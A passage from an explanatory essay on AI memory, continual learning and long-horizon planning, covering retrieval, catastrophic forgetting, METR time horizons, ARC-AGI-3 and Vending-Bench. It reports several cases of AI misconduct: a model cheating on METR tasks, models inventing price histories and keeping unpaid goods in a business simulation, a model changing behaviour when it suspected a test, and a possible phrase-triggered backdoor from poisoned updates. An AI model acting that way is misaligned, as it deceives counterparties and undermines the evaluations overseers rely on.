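| None | 0% | $0.46 |
| Full transcripts | 95–100% | $1.26 |
| Retrieval of similar text | 35–70% | $0.73 |
| Summary rewritten after each session | 70–100% | $0.95 |
| List of facts that overwrites old values | 75–100% | $0.66 |
| List of facts plus retrieval | 50–80% | $1.11 |

The ranges cover the three kinds of work, and all the figures are for GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025. Retrieval did badly because it returned the old and new amounts together with nothing to show which was newer. Adding retrieval to the list of facts made the agent worse, since it brought back the outdated values that the list had removed.

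The agent didn't always use the right fact, even when it was retrieved. Retrieval put the latest value into the context in 55 of the hard cases, but the agent acted on it in only 30 of them. The true count was probably a little higher than 30, because the software sometimes missed values that the agent had written in a different format. Even with full transcripts, the agent succeeded in only 60% of the support tasks that required several facts at once.

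Each result comes from only ten series of tasks. Stronger models should handle two conflicting amounts more sensibly, but Mishra and Mishra found the same pattern in a brief check with Claude Sonnet 5. Dating each chunk might fix much of the problem, which would make it a fault in the memory software more than in the model.

### What the hippocampus does differently

The hippocampus, which Hassabis studied for his doctorate, can record an experience after a single exposure. Over the following days, months or years, other parts of the brain absorb some of it into a person's general knowledge. Neuroscientists call this consolidation. Part of it happens during sleep, when the brain replays episodes from the day. DeepMind borrowed the idea of replay for its early game-playing system.

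Henry Molaison, an American patient, lost much of his hippocampus on both sides in a 1953 operation. He could still hold a normal conversation, but afterwards he didn't remember having it. A model whose only memory is its context window is in much the same position.

Hassabis's contrast is mainly about choosing what to store. "Don't store everything, just store the important things," he told Kantrowitz, adding that the brain does this. In an interview that Sina's *让AI像爱因斯坦？* (2026) paraphrases in Chinese, he said only a small part of what a system takes in has real value. The system would need to extract that part and combine it with its existing knowledge without overwriting the rest. He thought AI might need something like sleep to do this.

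The comparison with the brain suggests that machines need to work this way, but doesn't prove it. The brain may be selective because it has limited space, and that selectivity makes people forget useful things and misremember others. Hassabis accepts that a computer could in principle store everything perfectly. His argument then depends on how hard it is to find what matters for the decision at hand, which he told Y Combinator was "non-trivial".

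A retrieval system also selects information, but it can do so after a question is asked, whereas the brain does much of its selecting before it is clear what will be needed. Selecting later allows a better choice, provided that the system can store everything and the question contains enough clues to find the right information.

### Whether long contexts and retrieval are enough

A text record of everything a person reads, hears and says would take up little space. If that is 50,000 words a day, at about three-quarters of a word per token, it comes to roughly 24 million tokens a year. As plain text, that is about 100 MB, a tiny fraction of a phone's storage. A system could search this record and put the most relevant few hundred thousand tokens into the context window of a model like Astra, which can find a passage in text of that length almost without error.

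On this view, AI memory doesn't need a breakthrough modelled on the brain. OpenAI's scores on the MRCR benchmark rose from 36.6% to 96.3% in six months, and Willison suggested that it might have overcome one of the field's persistent problems. Hendrycks and colleagues would call such a system a workaround, but that matters little to users if the system gives them the right answer.

The case is persuasive for facts in text. Better software and stronger models could probably fix the remaining failures, such as acting on an outdated refund. The case is weaker for live video, where a system must either decide what to keep long before anyone asks about it or store and search everything. Hassabis's emphasis on selection makes the most sense there.

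Neither side says much about skill. An assistant can store every correction its user has made and look them up before each task, but it has to reread them every time, whereas a person who gets the same correction often enough becomes better at the job.

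## Learning after training ends

In February 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, told Anthropic's Dario Amodei that his video editors spend months learning his taste and what his audience likes. Patel said a language model does perhaps a seven-out-of-ten job of picking the best clips from a transcript, but he can't help it get better over time as he could with an employee.

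He could write down his preferences and have the model read them before each job, but these notes would serve as memory without changing the model's weights. *Teaching AI to learn*, a January 2026 article in Transformer, compares a chatbot that relies on notes to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and tattoos clues on his body.

In practice, memory and continual learning overlap. An editor could learn over months that Patel dislikes pauses longer than two seconds, or read it in a note. The difference between memory and continual learning matters more for skills that are hard to put into words, such as sensing when an anecdote has gone on too long.

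### Why new training damages old skills

Developers can train a released model further, but it is hard to do so without damaging what the model already does well. Researchers call the sudden loss of old abilities catastrophic forgetting. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016), a DeepMind paper by James Kirkpatrick, Demis Hassabis and others, explains that it happens when a network learns tasks one after another, because training on the new task changes weights that the old task depends on.

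A model with three weights can show the problem. It multiplies each of three inputs by its own weight and adds the results. The old task has the inputs 1, 1 and 0 and the correct answer 2, and training has settled on the weights 1, 1 and 0. The new task has the inputs 1, 0 and 1 and the correct answer 3. The model's answer is 1, so training raises the first and third weights by 1 each to get the new answer right. But the old task also uses the first weight, so the model's answer to that task rises from 2 to 3.

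The model could have done both tasks, since the weights 1, 1 and 2 give the correct answer to each. Training didn't find these weights because it measured only the error on the new task.

### Replaying old experience

One remedy is to keep practising the old material. DeepMind's deep Q-network (DQN), which learned to play Atari games in the 2010s, stored up to a million recent moments of play. Each record contained the screen, the system's action, the change in score and what came next. DQN trained on small random batches from this store instead of only the latest moments. Otherwise, a long spell in one part of a game would have shifted the weights towards whatever worked there. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, so replay protected skills within a game but didn't produce a single network that mastered all the games in turn.

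In the three-weight model, replay means training on both tasks together, which produces weights that give correct answers on both. Developers of language models do something similar when they mix older data with new. Transformer's article describes updating a model as retraining it on everything it had already learned plus the new material. A commenter objected that developers can continue training from the existing weights and mix in some of the older data, which is much cheaper.

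*Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) points out that replay becomes more of a burden as a model gains experience, because the model has to rehearse an ever larger body of text. Modern models also go through several rounds of training, so developers have to preserve the results of each.

### Protecting important weights

Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed a method that doesn't need the old data, called elastic weight consolidation. After the old task, the software estimates how important each weight was to it. During training on the new task, it minimises

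L = L_new + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ,old)²

Here L_new is the error on the new task, θᵢ is a weight, θᵢ,old is its value after the old task, and λ sets the overall strength of the penalty. Fᵢ is the weight's importance, called its Fisher information. To estimate it, the software measures how sharply the log-probability of the model's answers changes when the weight changes slightly, then squares this and averages it over examples. The penalty acts like a spring on each weight, stiffer for the important ones.

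In the small example, the third weight had no effect on the old task because its input was 0. Its importance is therefore 0, so training can change it freely. The model ends up with weights 1, 1 and 2, and both answers are right.

The method does worse without a spare weight. Suppose the model has only the first two weights, and the new task has the inputs 1 and 0. If the penalty on the first weight counts as much as the new error, that weight goes from 1 to 2, and the model's output is off by 1 on both tasks. Weights of 3 and −1 would solve both, but the penalty treats each weight separately, so it doesn't account for how lowering one can offset raising the other.

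Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) published a replication under the same title as the original paper, *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. They tested the method on images of handwritten digits, shuffling the pixels or rotating the images to create new tasks. The method greatly reduced forgetting but made learning new tasks slightly less efficient. These tasks are tiny compared with those a language model handles.

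### Updating only a few memory slots

Lin and colleagues, who work mostly at Meta, built spare capacity into a language model with 1.3 billion weights by replacing part of its twelfth layer with a pool of a million memory slots. Each slot has a key and a value, as in attention, but here both are trainable weights. For each token, the layer picks the few slots whose keys match best.

Training every slot that a new fact touched still caused forgetting, because some slots serve general purposes such as grammar. The researchers therefore borrowed a formula from document search to find the slots most specific to the new material:

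score = (slot's share of all slot uses in this batch) × log((N + 1) / (n + 1))

A batch is the group of texts used in one training step. N is the number of batches in a sample of ordinary web text, here 1,000, and n is how many of those use the slot. A slot used in all 1,000 batches gets a score of 0, since log(1) = 0. A slot that accounts for 1% of the uses in the new batch but is used in only nine of the 1,000 batches gets 0.01 × log(1,001/10), or about 0.046. The software trains the 500 slots with the highest scores and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

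In the main test, the model learned 1,000 trivia facts one after another, each from a batch of 64 paraphrases. One fact was that the cat in the British sitcom *Rising Damp* was called Vienna, and the model could learn it by changing 25 slots. The researchers then measured how much worse the model had become at NaturalQuestions, a separate set of factual questions.

| What training could change | Drop in NaturalQuestions score |
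|---|---|
| All the weights | 89% |
| Small added matrices (a method called LoRA) | 71% |
| The 500 most specific slots | 11% |

The sparse method also learned the new facts at least as well as the others. It used a different optimiser (the procedure that turns errors into weight changes), but it still forgot less when all three methods used the same one. The percentages look more dramatic than the underlying scores because the ordinary model started at only about 0.14 out of 1 and so had little factual knowledge to lose.

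A follow-up, *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026), added memory layers to pre-trained language models. Models trained this way again forgot very little, whereas changing all the weights made models much worse at school maths. This makes the method more practical, because a company could add it to a model it already has.

Both papers mainly test whether a model learns facts, which it could look up instead. Lin and colleagues acknowledge this and say their aim is broader. For example, they want a programming agent to get better at programming from its mistakes. It isn't clear how looking up old episodes would achieve that, but remembering a fact such as a cat's name is also weak evidence that their method could.

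### Parts that learn at different speeds

*Nested Learning* (2025), by Ali Behrouz and colleagues at Google, draws on how the brain combines fast and slow learning. Its model, Hope, extends Google's earlier Titans design with a series of memory blocks that update at different rates.

If one block updates every 100 tokens and another every 10,000, a strange 100-token remark could be all the text used for one of the fast block's updates, but it would be only 1% of the text used for the slow block's next update. The fast block can adapt to the current conversation while the slow block keeps what has proved useful over a longer period.

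Behrouz and colleagues see forgetting as a natural consequence of compression. A network with limited capacity has to lose some information to make room for more, so the aim is to control what it loses. This fits the example with two weights, which can satisfy two different tasks exactly but usually not three.

Hope beat standard designs on several benchmarks, but it had at most 1.3 billion weights, far fewer than leading models. When an investor asked Behrouz whether the work might be enough for continual learning, he replied, "I doubt that." Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on the subject, told Transformer that the method was probably just making the model "forget a little bit less". The published tests didn't measure whether Hope could pick up new skills in real settings, as Patel wants an editor to do.

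### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

The training method also affects how much a model forgets. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate written answers. They trained a language model with 3 billion weights on maths, science questions or tool use, and a robot model on picking up a can. The reinforcement learning used only a reward for success. They trained dozens of versions with different settings, then tested them on unrelated skills.

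With reinforcement learning, the models improved at the new task while their scores on earlier tasks hardly changed. Supervised training reached similar results on the new task but damaged the old skills. The damage was worst in maths, where even a small gain on the new task came with a sharp drop on the earlier ones.

The best predictor of forgetting was how far training had moved the model's answers on the new task from those of the original model. The researchers measured this with the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

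KL = Σ p_old(y) log(p_old(y) / p_new(y))

where p_old(y) and p_new(y) are the probabilities of answer y before and after training. For example, a model might give one correct answer 60% of the time, a different correct answer 20% of the time, and a wrong answer otherwise. Reinforcement learning rewards both correct answers, so it might scale them up to 72% and 24%. The divergence is about 0.18. If the supervised examples all use the rarer answer, training might instead move the model to 2% and 94%. It would also be right 96% of the time, but the divergence would be about 2.05.

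A curve based on this divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image experiment and 71% in the language models. In the image experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues also worked out which correct labels would change the model least, and used them to train a version with supervised learning. It forgot even less than the version trained by reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning's advantage therefore comes from staying close to the original model, which it does naturally because it trains on the model's own attempts.

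This also limits what reinforcement learning can teach, because it can only reward answers that the model sometimes produces. A model trying to guess a new colleague's ten-digit phone number would have a 1 in 10 billion chance of getting it right, and every wrong guess would get the same reward of 0. Reading the number once would give the model every digit. Reinforcement learning is better suited to skills the model already partly has, as long as someone can judge the results.

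### What companies already use

Some narrow systems already learn continually. Factories like Bosch's often produce too much sensor data to keep it all and retrain models repeatedly. Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, tested continual learning on five years of Bosch maintenance data covering 25 product configurations. It reduced cost-related measures by more than 40% compared with alternatives such as ordinary fine-tuning and a separate model for each configuration. The software company MVTec also sells continual learning for factory image recognition, as Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (2026) reported.

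The closest example among language models may be Composer, a programming model from the company Cursor. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Charlie O'Neill, who heads model training at the AI company Baseten, described it as an example of feeding everyday use back into training. According to 张's Chinese report on the discussion, *我们距离RSI还有多远*, Cursor tests a new version every five hours, releases it if it has improved and otherwise discards it. Even at this pace, Cursor trains one model centrally for everyone, so no customer gets a version that has learned their particular habits.

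O'Neill said that forgetting reappears when developers make hundreds of small updates for a single company or task, and models lose general abilities. This happens with supervised training and also when a teacher model corrects the student's own attempts. The second case suggests that training on a model's own output is not enough to prevent forgetting, perhaps because small shifts add up. Reinforcement learning preserves abilities better, he said, but adds little new knowledge, which agrees with Shenfeld and colleagues' explanation.

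Others are trying to build models that train continually. Jessy Lin, who led the sparse memory work, cofounded Engram, which describes its models on its website as "always training", according to Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, cofounded Oak Lab to build agents that learn from their own experience. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". Both companies are selling an approach, and neither has yet shown a leading language model that keeps learning for months while in use.

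### Cost, privacy and safety

Even a method that never forgot anything would be awkward to offer to a billion people. If each user had a personal copy of a model with 70 billion weights, at 2 bytes per weight, a million users would need 140 petabytes of storage. LoRA makes personal versions much smaller. It leaves a weight matrix W fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, so the model uses

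W + BA

If W has 8,192 rows and columns, and the shorter side of B and A is 16, then B and A contain about 262,000 numbers in total, compared with 67 million in W. If the complete set of additions takes up 100 MB, a million users need 100 terabytes. Removing the additions restores the original model exactly. But the additions have limited capacity for new skills, and Lin and colleagues' results show that using them can still harm old ones. The company would also have to pay for training and for switching between users' versions.

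Privacy is another problem. A user who regrets telling a chatbot something can delete it from the chatbot's notes, but removing it from the weights is much harder. In Lin and colleagues' model, a typical fact involved 100 to 500 slots. A company could record the changes and reverse them, but later facts might have altered the same slots. A company that trains one shared model on everyone's conversations also has to keep it from revealing one customer's plans to another.

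People could also teach a model the wrong things on purpose. Transformer warns that if models updated after every piece of feedback, bad actors could easily make them racist. Testing each version before release, as Cursor does, would catch an update that made the model worse at programming, but it might miss one that made the model write code with a security flaw only when a request contained a particular phrase.

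Safety tests also apply only to the model as it was on the day of the test. The computer scientist Yejin Choi said at Davos in January that if models keep learning, earlier safety tests "may not be valid anymore". A three-week review would span about 100 of Cursor's five-hour cycles, and personal weights would multiply the number of versions by the number of users. Patel argued in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (2026) that current safety rules depend on a clear boundary between training and release, which continual learning would remove.

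Developers could run quick automatic tests on every update and thorough ones periodically. They could also limit how far updates move a model, using Shenfeld and colleagues' measure, which doesn't require data from old tasks. But the measure predicts the loss of skills on average, and a small average shift could hide a dangerous change in a rare situation.

### Whether models need to learn on the job

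Patel made his case in a June 2025 essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast website. He had probably spent over a hundred hours building AI tools to help produce his show, and found it hard to get normal, humanlike work out of language models. He blamed this more on abilities the models lack than on slow-moving managers, and called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem". Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, later agreed with him.

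In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel also noted that AI companies were spending heavily to train models in particular skills, such as using Excel. He argued that this was pointless if models would soon learn on the job, and that AGI wasn't imminent if they wouldn't. The first claim seems too strong. To save time, companies teach employees software they could work out for themselves, and a model only has to learn Excel once for all its users.

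Amodei told Patel in February that broad training and learning within the context window might be enough for what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center". He wasn't certain, but expected the two to get at least most of the way. He said a million tokens can represent days of human learning, and that making the window longer is an engineering problem. His main example was programming, where a new engineer might need six months to understand a large body of code that a model can read at the start of a job. Patel replied that programming is unusual because so much of what a worker needs to know is already written down in the code.

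An essay from the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2026 explained the argument against weight updates in more detail. During training, models need perhaps a million times as many examples as people do, but the company pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. Users care about how well the model learns within a session, and this has been improving.

The arithmetic supports Amodei's view for work that exists mostly as text. Everything a person reads, hears and says in six months comes to about 12 million tokens. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* estimates that context lengths have been growing 30-fold a year, a rate that would take a million-token window past 12 million within a year. But the longest context windows have grown less steadily than that. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro could hold about 2 million tokens, while the much newer GPT-6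 Astra holds a million. At Astra's price, reading 12 million tokens would cost $120 each time without a discount for reused text.

Frequent retraining could address a different part of the problem. In the September discussion, O'Neill and his fellow guests expected companies to go from releasing a model every three months to every week, then every day and eventually every hour. The guests would consider continual learning properly solved once releases were hourly. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, added that continuing to train one base model eventually stops helping, so developers have to start again with a new one. Retraining can keep a model up to date with the news and teach it skills that many users need. It won't teach a model one client's taste unless that client's feedback is in the training data and affects the version that client uses.

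Amodei said that Anthropic was also working on continual learning and had a good chance of solving it within a year or two. He guessed that an AI able to match a human editor with six months' experience was one to three years away, with odds of about 50/50.

Patel changed his forecast in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (13 November 2026), writing that he now expects superintelligence by 2030 because AI will soon do AI research. Eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, he maintained that models are still less productive because of the learning abilities they lack. GPT-6, he said, "can solve Millennium Prize problems, but it can't be my video editor".

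Patel already has a partial substitute for learning after training. In an advertisement that accompanied the September discussion, he described how his team uses an assistant called Grok Bot. It matches his notes to moments in a rough cut, consults a file of his preferences, suggests edits and sends him the clips it rates highest. Grok Bot is a sponsor's product, so his praise is weak evidence of its quality, but his account shows how much an assistant can do with notes in the job he uses as his example.

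A fair test would give an AI system a hundred videos to edit for the same client, with feedback after each one, and compare its last ten with its first ten. Researchers could run the test once with notes and once with weight updates, and have human editors do the same work. If the system with notes improved as much as the people did, Amodei would be right about this job, and Hassabis's definition, which concerns what a system can do, wouldn't require changing the weights. For now, the case for notes is strongest in programming and other work that leaves a full written record, and weakest in jobs where the client can recognise a good result but can't explain why it's good.

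## Planning over long periods

Building an audience for a video channel over two years is one long job, whereas editing a hundred videos is a hundred short ones, even if the editor improves along the way. The long job involves carrying out thousands of steps without losing track, choosing subgoals that serve the larger goal (such as better guests or a regular schedule), and revising the plan when a rival appears or the platform changes its rules. People can be good at one of these and bad at another, so an excellent strategist may still forget to book the studio.

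Hassabis uses long-term planning mainly to mean choosing subgoals and revising plans. His example at Davos was someone who spends four years on a degree to get a better job in ten years. That person has to guess which qualifications employers will want by then, and may have to change course halfway through. Most tests of AI on long tasks measure how well it carries out steps more than how well it plans, probably because carrying out steps is easier to score.

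### How small errors add up

Suppose a task has n steps, all of which must succeed, and a model gets each one right with probability p regardless of what happened before. Its chance of finishing without an error is pⁿ, which falls to one half when

n = ln 0.5 / ln p

| Success rate per step | Steps at even odds | Steps at 80% odds |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | 23 | 7 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
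| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

Raising a model's accuracy on each step from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one point to its score on a test of single steps, but lets it finish tasks about ten times as long. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha et al., 2025) uses this arithmetic to argue that progress can look slow on short tests while the length of the tasks a model can finish grows very fast.

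To measure execution alone, "The Illusion of Diminishing Returns" gave models both the plan and the knowledge they needed. Each model received a dictionary that paired words with numbers. In every turn, it had to look up some words and add their numbers to a running total. Larger models kept the total right for many more turns than smaller ones, even when the smaller ones were almost perfect on a single turn.

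Accuracy per step also fell as the job went on, partly because the text grew longer and partly because models made more mistakes when the record of earlier turns already contained some. This makes sense for a system trained to continue text, because another wrong sum is a more likely continuation of a record full of them. Larger models had the same problem, but letting models think before answering largely removed it. With thinking, GPT-5 could carry out more than 1,000 steps in one turn.

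These errors make pⁿ too optimistic, since one mistake leads to others. But in most real work the formula is too pessimistic, because it treats every mistake as permanent. Suppose a model gets 99% of steps right, and checking finds and repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes. Only one step in 1,000 then leaves a lasting error, so the model has about an even chance of completing 693 steps without one, instead of 69. A model that gets only half its steps right would have almost no chance of completing 1,000 steps without checking, but with a perfect checker it could retry each failed step and finish in about 2,000 attempts.

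In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model manages a simulated vending machine for a year, which takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. A model that got 99.9% of messages right would have at most a 5% chance of completing the year without a mistake. The leading models still make a good profit because they can correct a bad order the following week. Some actions, such as paying a fraudulent supplier, are much harder to undo.

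### METR's time horizons

The best-known measure of how well AI models handle long tasks comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates them. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, published by METR, defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, at which the model is expected to reach a given success rate.

METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to complete tasks as quickly as they can. The length of a task is usually the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, it counts as a two-hour task. METR then runs a model six times on each task and fits a logistic curve to the results:

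P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives 50%. METR's 80% horizon is the task length at which the curve passes through 80%. If h is two hours and b is 1, for example, the 80% horizon is 30 minutes and the 99% horizon is about 73 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks.

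In METR's tests, GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Over six runs at each task that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If every run had had a 50% chance of success, all six would have had the same result on only about 3% of the tasks. GPT-5's failures therefore depended more on which tasks it could do than on bad luck at some step, and trying again would often not have helped.

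METR's newer figures are much less certain. On 8 May 2026 it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Only five of METR's 228 tasks take people that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. In June METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on some tasks. Its horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left those runs out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR considers none of these numbers robust. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are newer still, and their horizons may well be too long for the tasks to measure.

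*METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, estimated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, or doubling roughly every three and a half months, compared with threefold a year before 2024. It forecast that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing budgets and could no longer be scaled up so quickly.

A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can complete, though people often misread it as the length of time the model can work alone. Models usually finish these tasks several times faster than people do. The human times used to measure difficulty come from people new to the project, who need longer than an experienced colleague would. METR expects horizons to differ enormously between kinds of work. It found that models do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result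 instead of relying on an automatic score.

METR's tasks come with a clear goal, so they don't test whether a model can choose one, which is the most important omission for Hassabis's purposes. A model may have to find its own way of debugging a program, but it doesn't have to decide whether the program is worth having. The tasks are also short by his standard. Four years of full-time study come to about 8,000 hours, 500 times the length at which METR's measurements become unreliable.

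### Two proofs written by teams of agents

Teams of agents have since completed projects far longer than anything in METR's collection. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of agents under one researcher wrote it in 11 days, according to Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*. In October *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*, from the company Axiom Math, announced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups. The human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. Dozens of agents directed by Axiom's staff completed the computer-checked version in 24 days.

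Both projects formalised proofs that people had already published, meaning they rewrote them so that a computer could check each step. The published proofs supplied most of the plan, and the checker kept mistakes from building up. These conditions are unusually favourable for a long task.

METR wouldn't count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could solve them at the same time. Formalising a proof is partly like this, since different agents can work on different lemmas, but it is somewhat harder to divide because the pieces must fit together and a poorly chosen definition can cause trouble hundreds of pages later. Axiom's project also exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor, so following those arguments line by line wouldn't have been enough.

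The two proofs are excellent evidence that AI can carry out very long tasks, but weaker evidence that it can choose subgoals, because the people in charge and the original mathematicians chose many of them.

### Tree search

In games, computers have been choosing their own subgoals for years, and AlphaGo is a good example of how. A typical Go position offers about 250 legal moves, so looking just four moves ahead would mean considering about four billion sequences. DeepMind trained one network to suggest promising moves and another to estimate the chance of winning from a position. AlphaGo then built up a tree of possible futures by repeating these steps:

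1. Start from the current position and keep following the move with the highest search score until the path leaves the tree.
2. Add the new position and estimate who is winning. AlphaGo combined the second network's estimate with the result of a quick simulated game.
3. Use that estimate to update the average result of every move along the path.

The search score is roughly

Q + cP√N / (1 + n)

where Q is the move's average result so far, P is the probability the first network gave it, N is the number of visits to the position, n is the number of times the search has tried the move, and c sets how much to explore. Suppose c is 1 and the search has visited a position 100 times. A move with Q = 0.55 and P = 0.5 that it has tried 80 times scores 0.61. Another with Q = 0.50 and P = 0.2 that it has tried only five times scores 0.83, so the search looks at that one next, even though its results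 have been slightly worse.

After many rounds of search, AlphaGo played the move it had tried most often. It searched again after each of the opponent's replies, so it revised its plan at every turn.

Some of this applies to language models. They already assign probabilities to possible next steps, much as AlphaGo's first network did. A model that thinks before answering can also try one approach, abandon it and try another. But this search is much looser, with no running count to direct the model back to options it has neglected. Such a count could have helped the blundering chess model Hassabis described.

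The rest of AlphaGo's method depends on knowing the rules. The program could work out exactly which position would follow a move and could take the move back. The same is true in Lean, which makes proofs a good subject for search. An agent that emails a supplier can't know the reply before sending the email, and it can't take the email back. Judging a half-finished plan is also harder than judging a Go position, because there may be no record of how millions of similar plans turned out.

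### Unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3, which Chollet (2026) introduced in March, tests whether a model can plan in games whose rules it hasn't been told. The player receives only a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and a set of permitted actions. It has to explore, infer the goal, build a model of how the environment works and plan a sequence of actions. Because the player must discover the goal, the games test the choice of subgoals as well as execution.

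Players are scored on how many actions they use compared with people. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, recruited about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level. The median excludes people who gave up, which makes it a somewhat demanding standard.

In March, people could solve all the games, while leading models scored below 1%. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, both released that spring, did no better, scoring 0.43% and 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. In May, the test was still good evidence that AI couldn't plan in unfamiliar settings.

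The case collapsed within four months. ARC Prize's *Results* give 7.78% for GPT-5.6 and 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 in July, then 99.95% for GPT-6 at the start of September. The newest scores still depend heavily on whether a model has only its own notes, as in the standard setup, or can use its developer's tools to keep track of a game. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports the December results for the standard setup:

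| Model | Standard setup | With the developer's tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Even in the standard setup, these scores are far higher than the spring scores. The original GPT-6 Astra, using OpenAI's tools, also needed fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than models even after models learned to finish the games.

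Some of the early failures seem to have been failures of memory. A player who forgets why a plan failed is likely to try it again, even if they are good at planning. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score tripled with one setting that kept its reasoning between moves and another that condensed its history. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level in the official setup, but Sol completed all six levels with the new settings.

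Other researchers improved the planning without changing the models. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what had happened so far, and plan inside it. Using Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, they reached about 99% on the public games in July. They could study those games while designing the method, and they reran the lowest-scoring games with a stronger model and kept the better score. Even so, existing models were much more capable than the official scores suggested.

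This method gives a language model a set of rules to search through, as AlphaGo had. GPT-6 Astra did something similar when ARC Prize let it run its own code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find routes, another for combat and a third to predict where patrols would move. A fourth compared predictions with what happened on the screen, so that Astra could correct its model of the game.

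Planning is easier in the games than in most of life, because the same action in the same situation always has the same result and each game has a definite end. ARC Prize says that it doesn't consider Astra to be AGI and that the games lack the complexity of the real world. Still, the games show that leading models can work out an unfamiliar environment and choose sensible subgoals, a large part of what seemed to be missing in the spring.

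### Simulated and real businesses

Running a business is a better test of whether a model can revise its plans. In Vending-Bench 2, Andon Labs gives a model $500 and a simulated year to make as much money as it can from a vending machine. It has to find suppliers, negotiate by email, set prices and keep the machine stocked. Some suppliers cheat or go bankrupt, deliveries arrive late and customers demand refunds. The model can keep notes and set reminders.

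GPT-6 Astra led Vending-Bench in September with an average of $15,515. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5, which made less than its predecessor, Opus 5. The most successful models used their tools at a steady rate all year and found good prices. This is fairly strong evidence that they can keep a long job going and recover from setbacks.

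However, the balances don't measure planning alone. Opus 5.5 invented price histories to bargain with suppliers, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for. A real supplier would probably stop delivering. The ranking also includes only models, so it doesn't show how well an experienced shopkeeper would do.

Claude Fable 5.2 came only 12th in November, although it has the highest score of the three models above in the standard version of ARC-AGI-3. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that the model recognised the simulation and remembered details from the paper about it. It suspected that bankrupt suppliers were traps and that complaints were part of the exam, and it placed orders too small to get wholesale prices. Its suspicions were partly correct, because Andon Labs builds such problems into the simulation. The low score may therefore reflect how the model behaves when it suspects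 a test more than how well it can plan.

Andon Labs has also put models in charge of real businesses. In April 2026 it gave a Gemini-powered agent called Mona about $21,000 to run a café in Stockholm, with people doing the physical work. Landymore (2026) reports in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that Mona arranged permits, electricity and hiring, but ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff and tinned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. By mid-May the café had spent more than $16,000 and sold $5,700 worth of food and drink. An Andon Labs employee blamed the context window, since Mona forgot past orders once they dropped out of it, which makes this another planning failure that began as a memory failure. The model Mona ran on is now old.

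In the newest test, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three leading models each thought up and ran five online businesses, and all 15 lost money. Each business started with $1,000, a bank account and a web browser, and ran for 77 hours from 30 November (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*).

| Model | Sales | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
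| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

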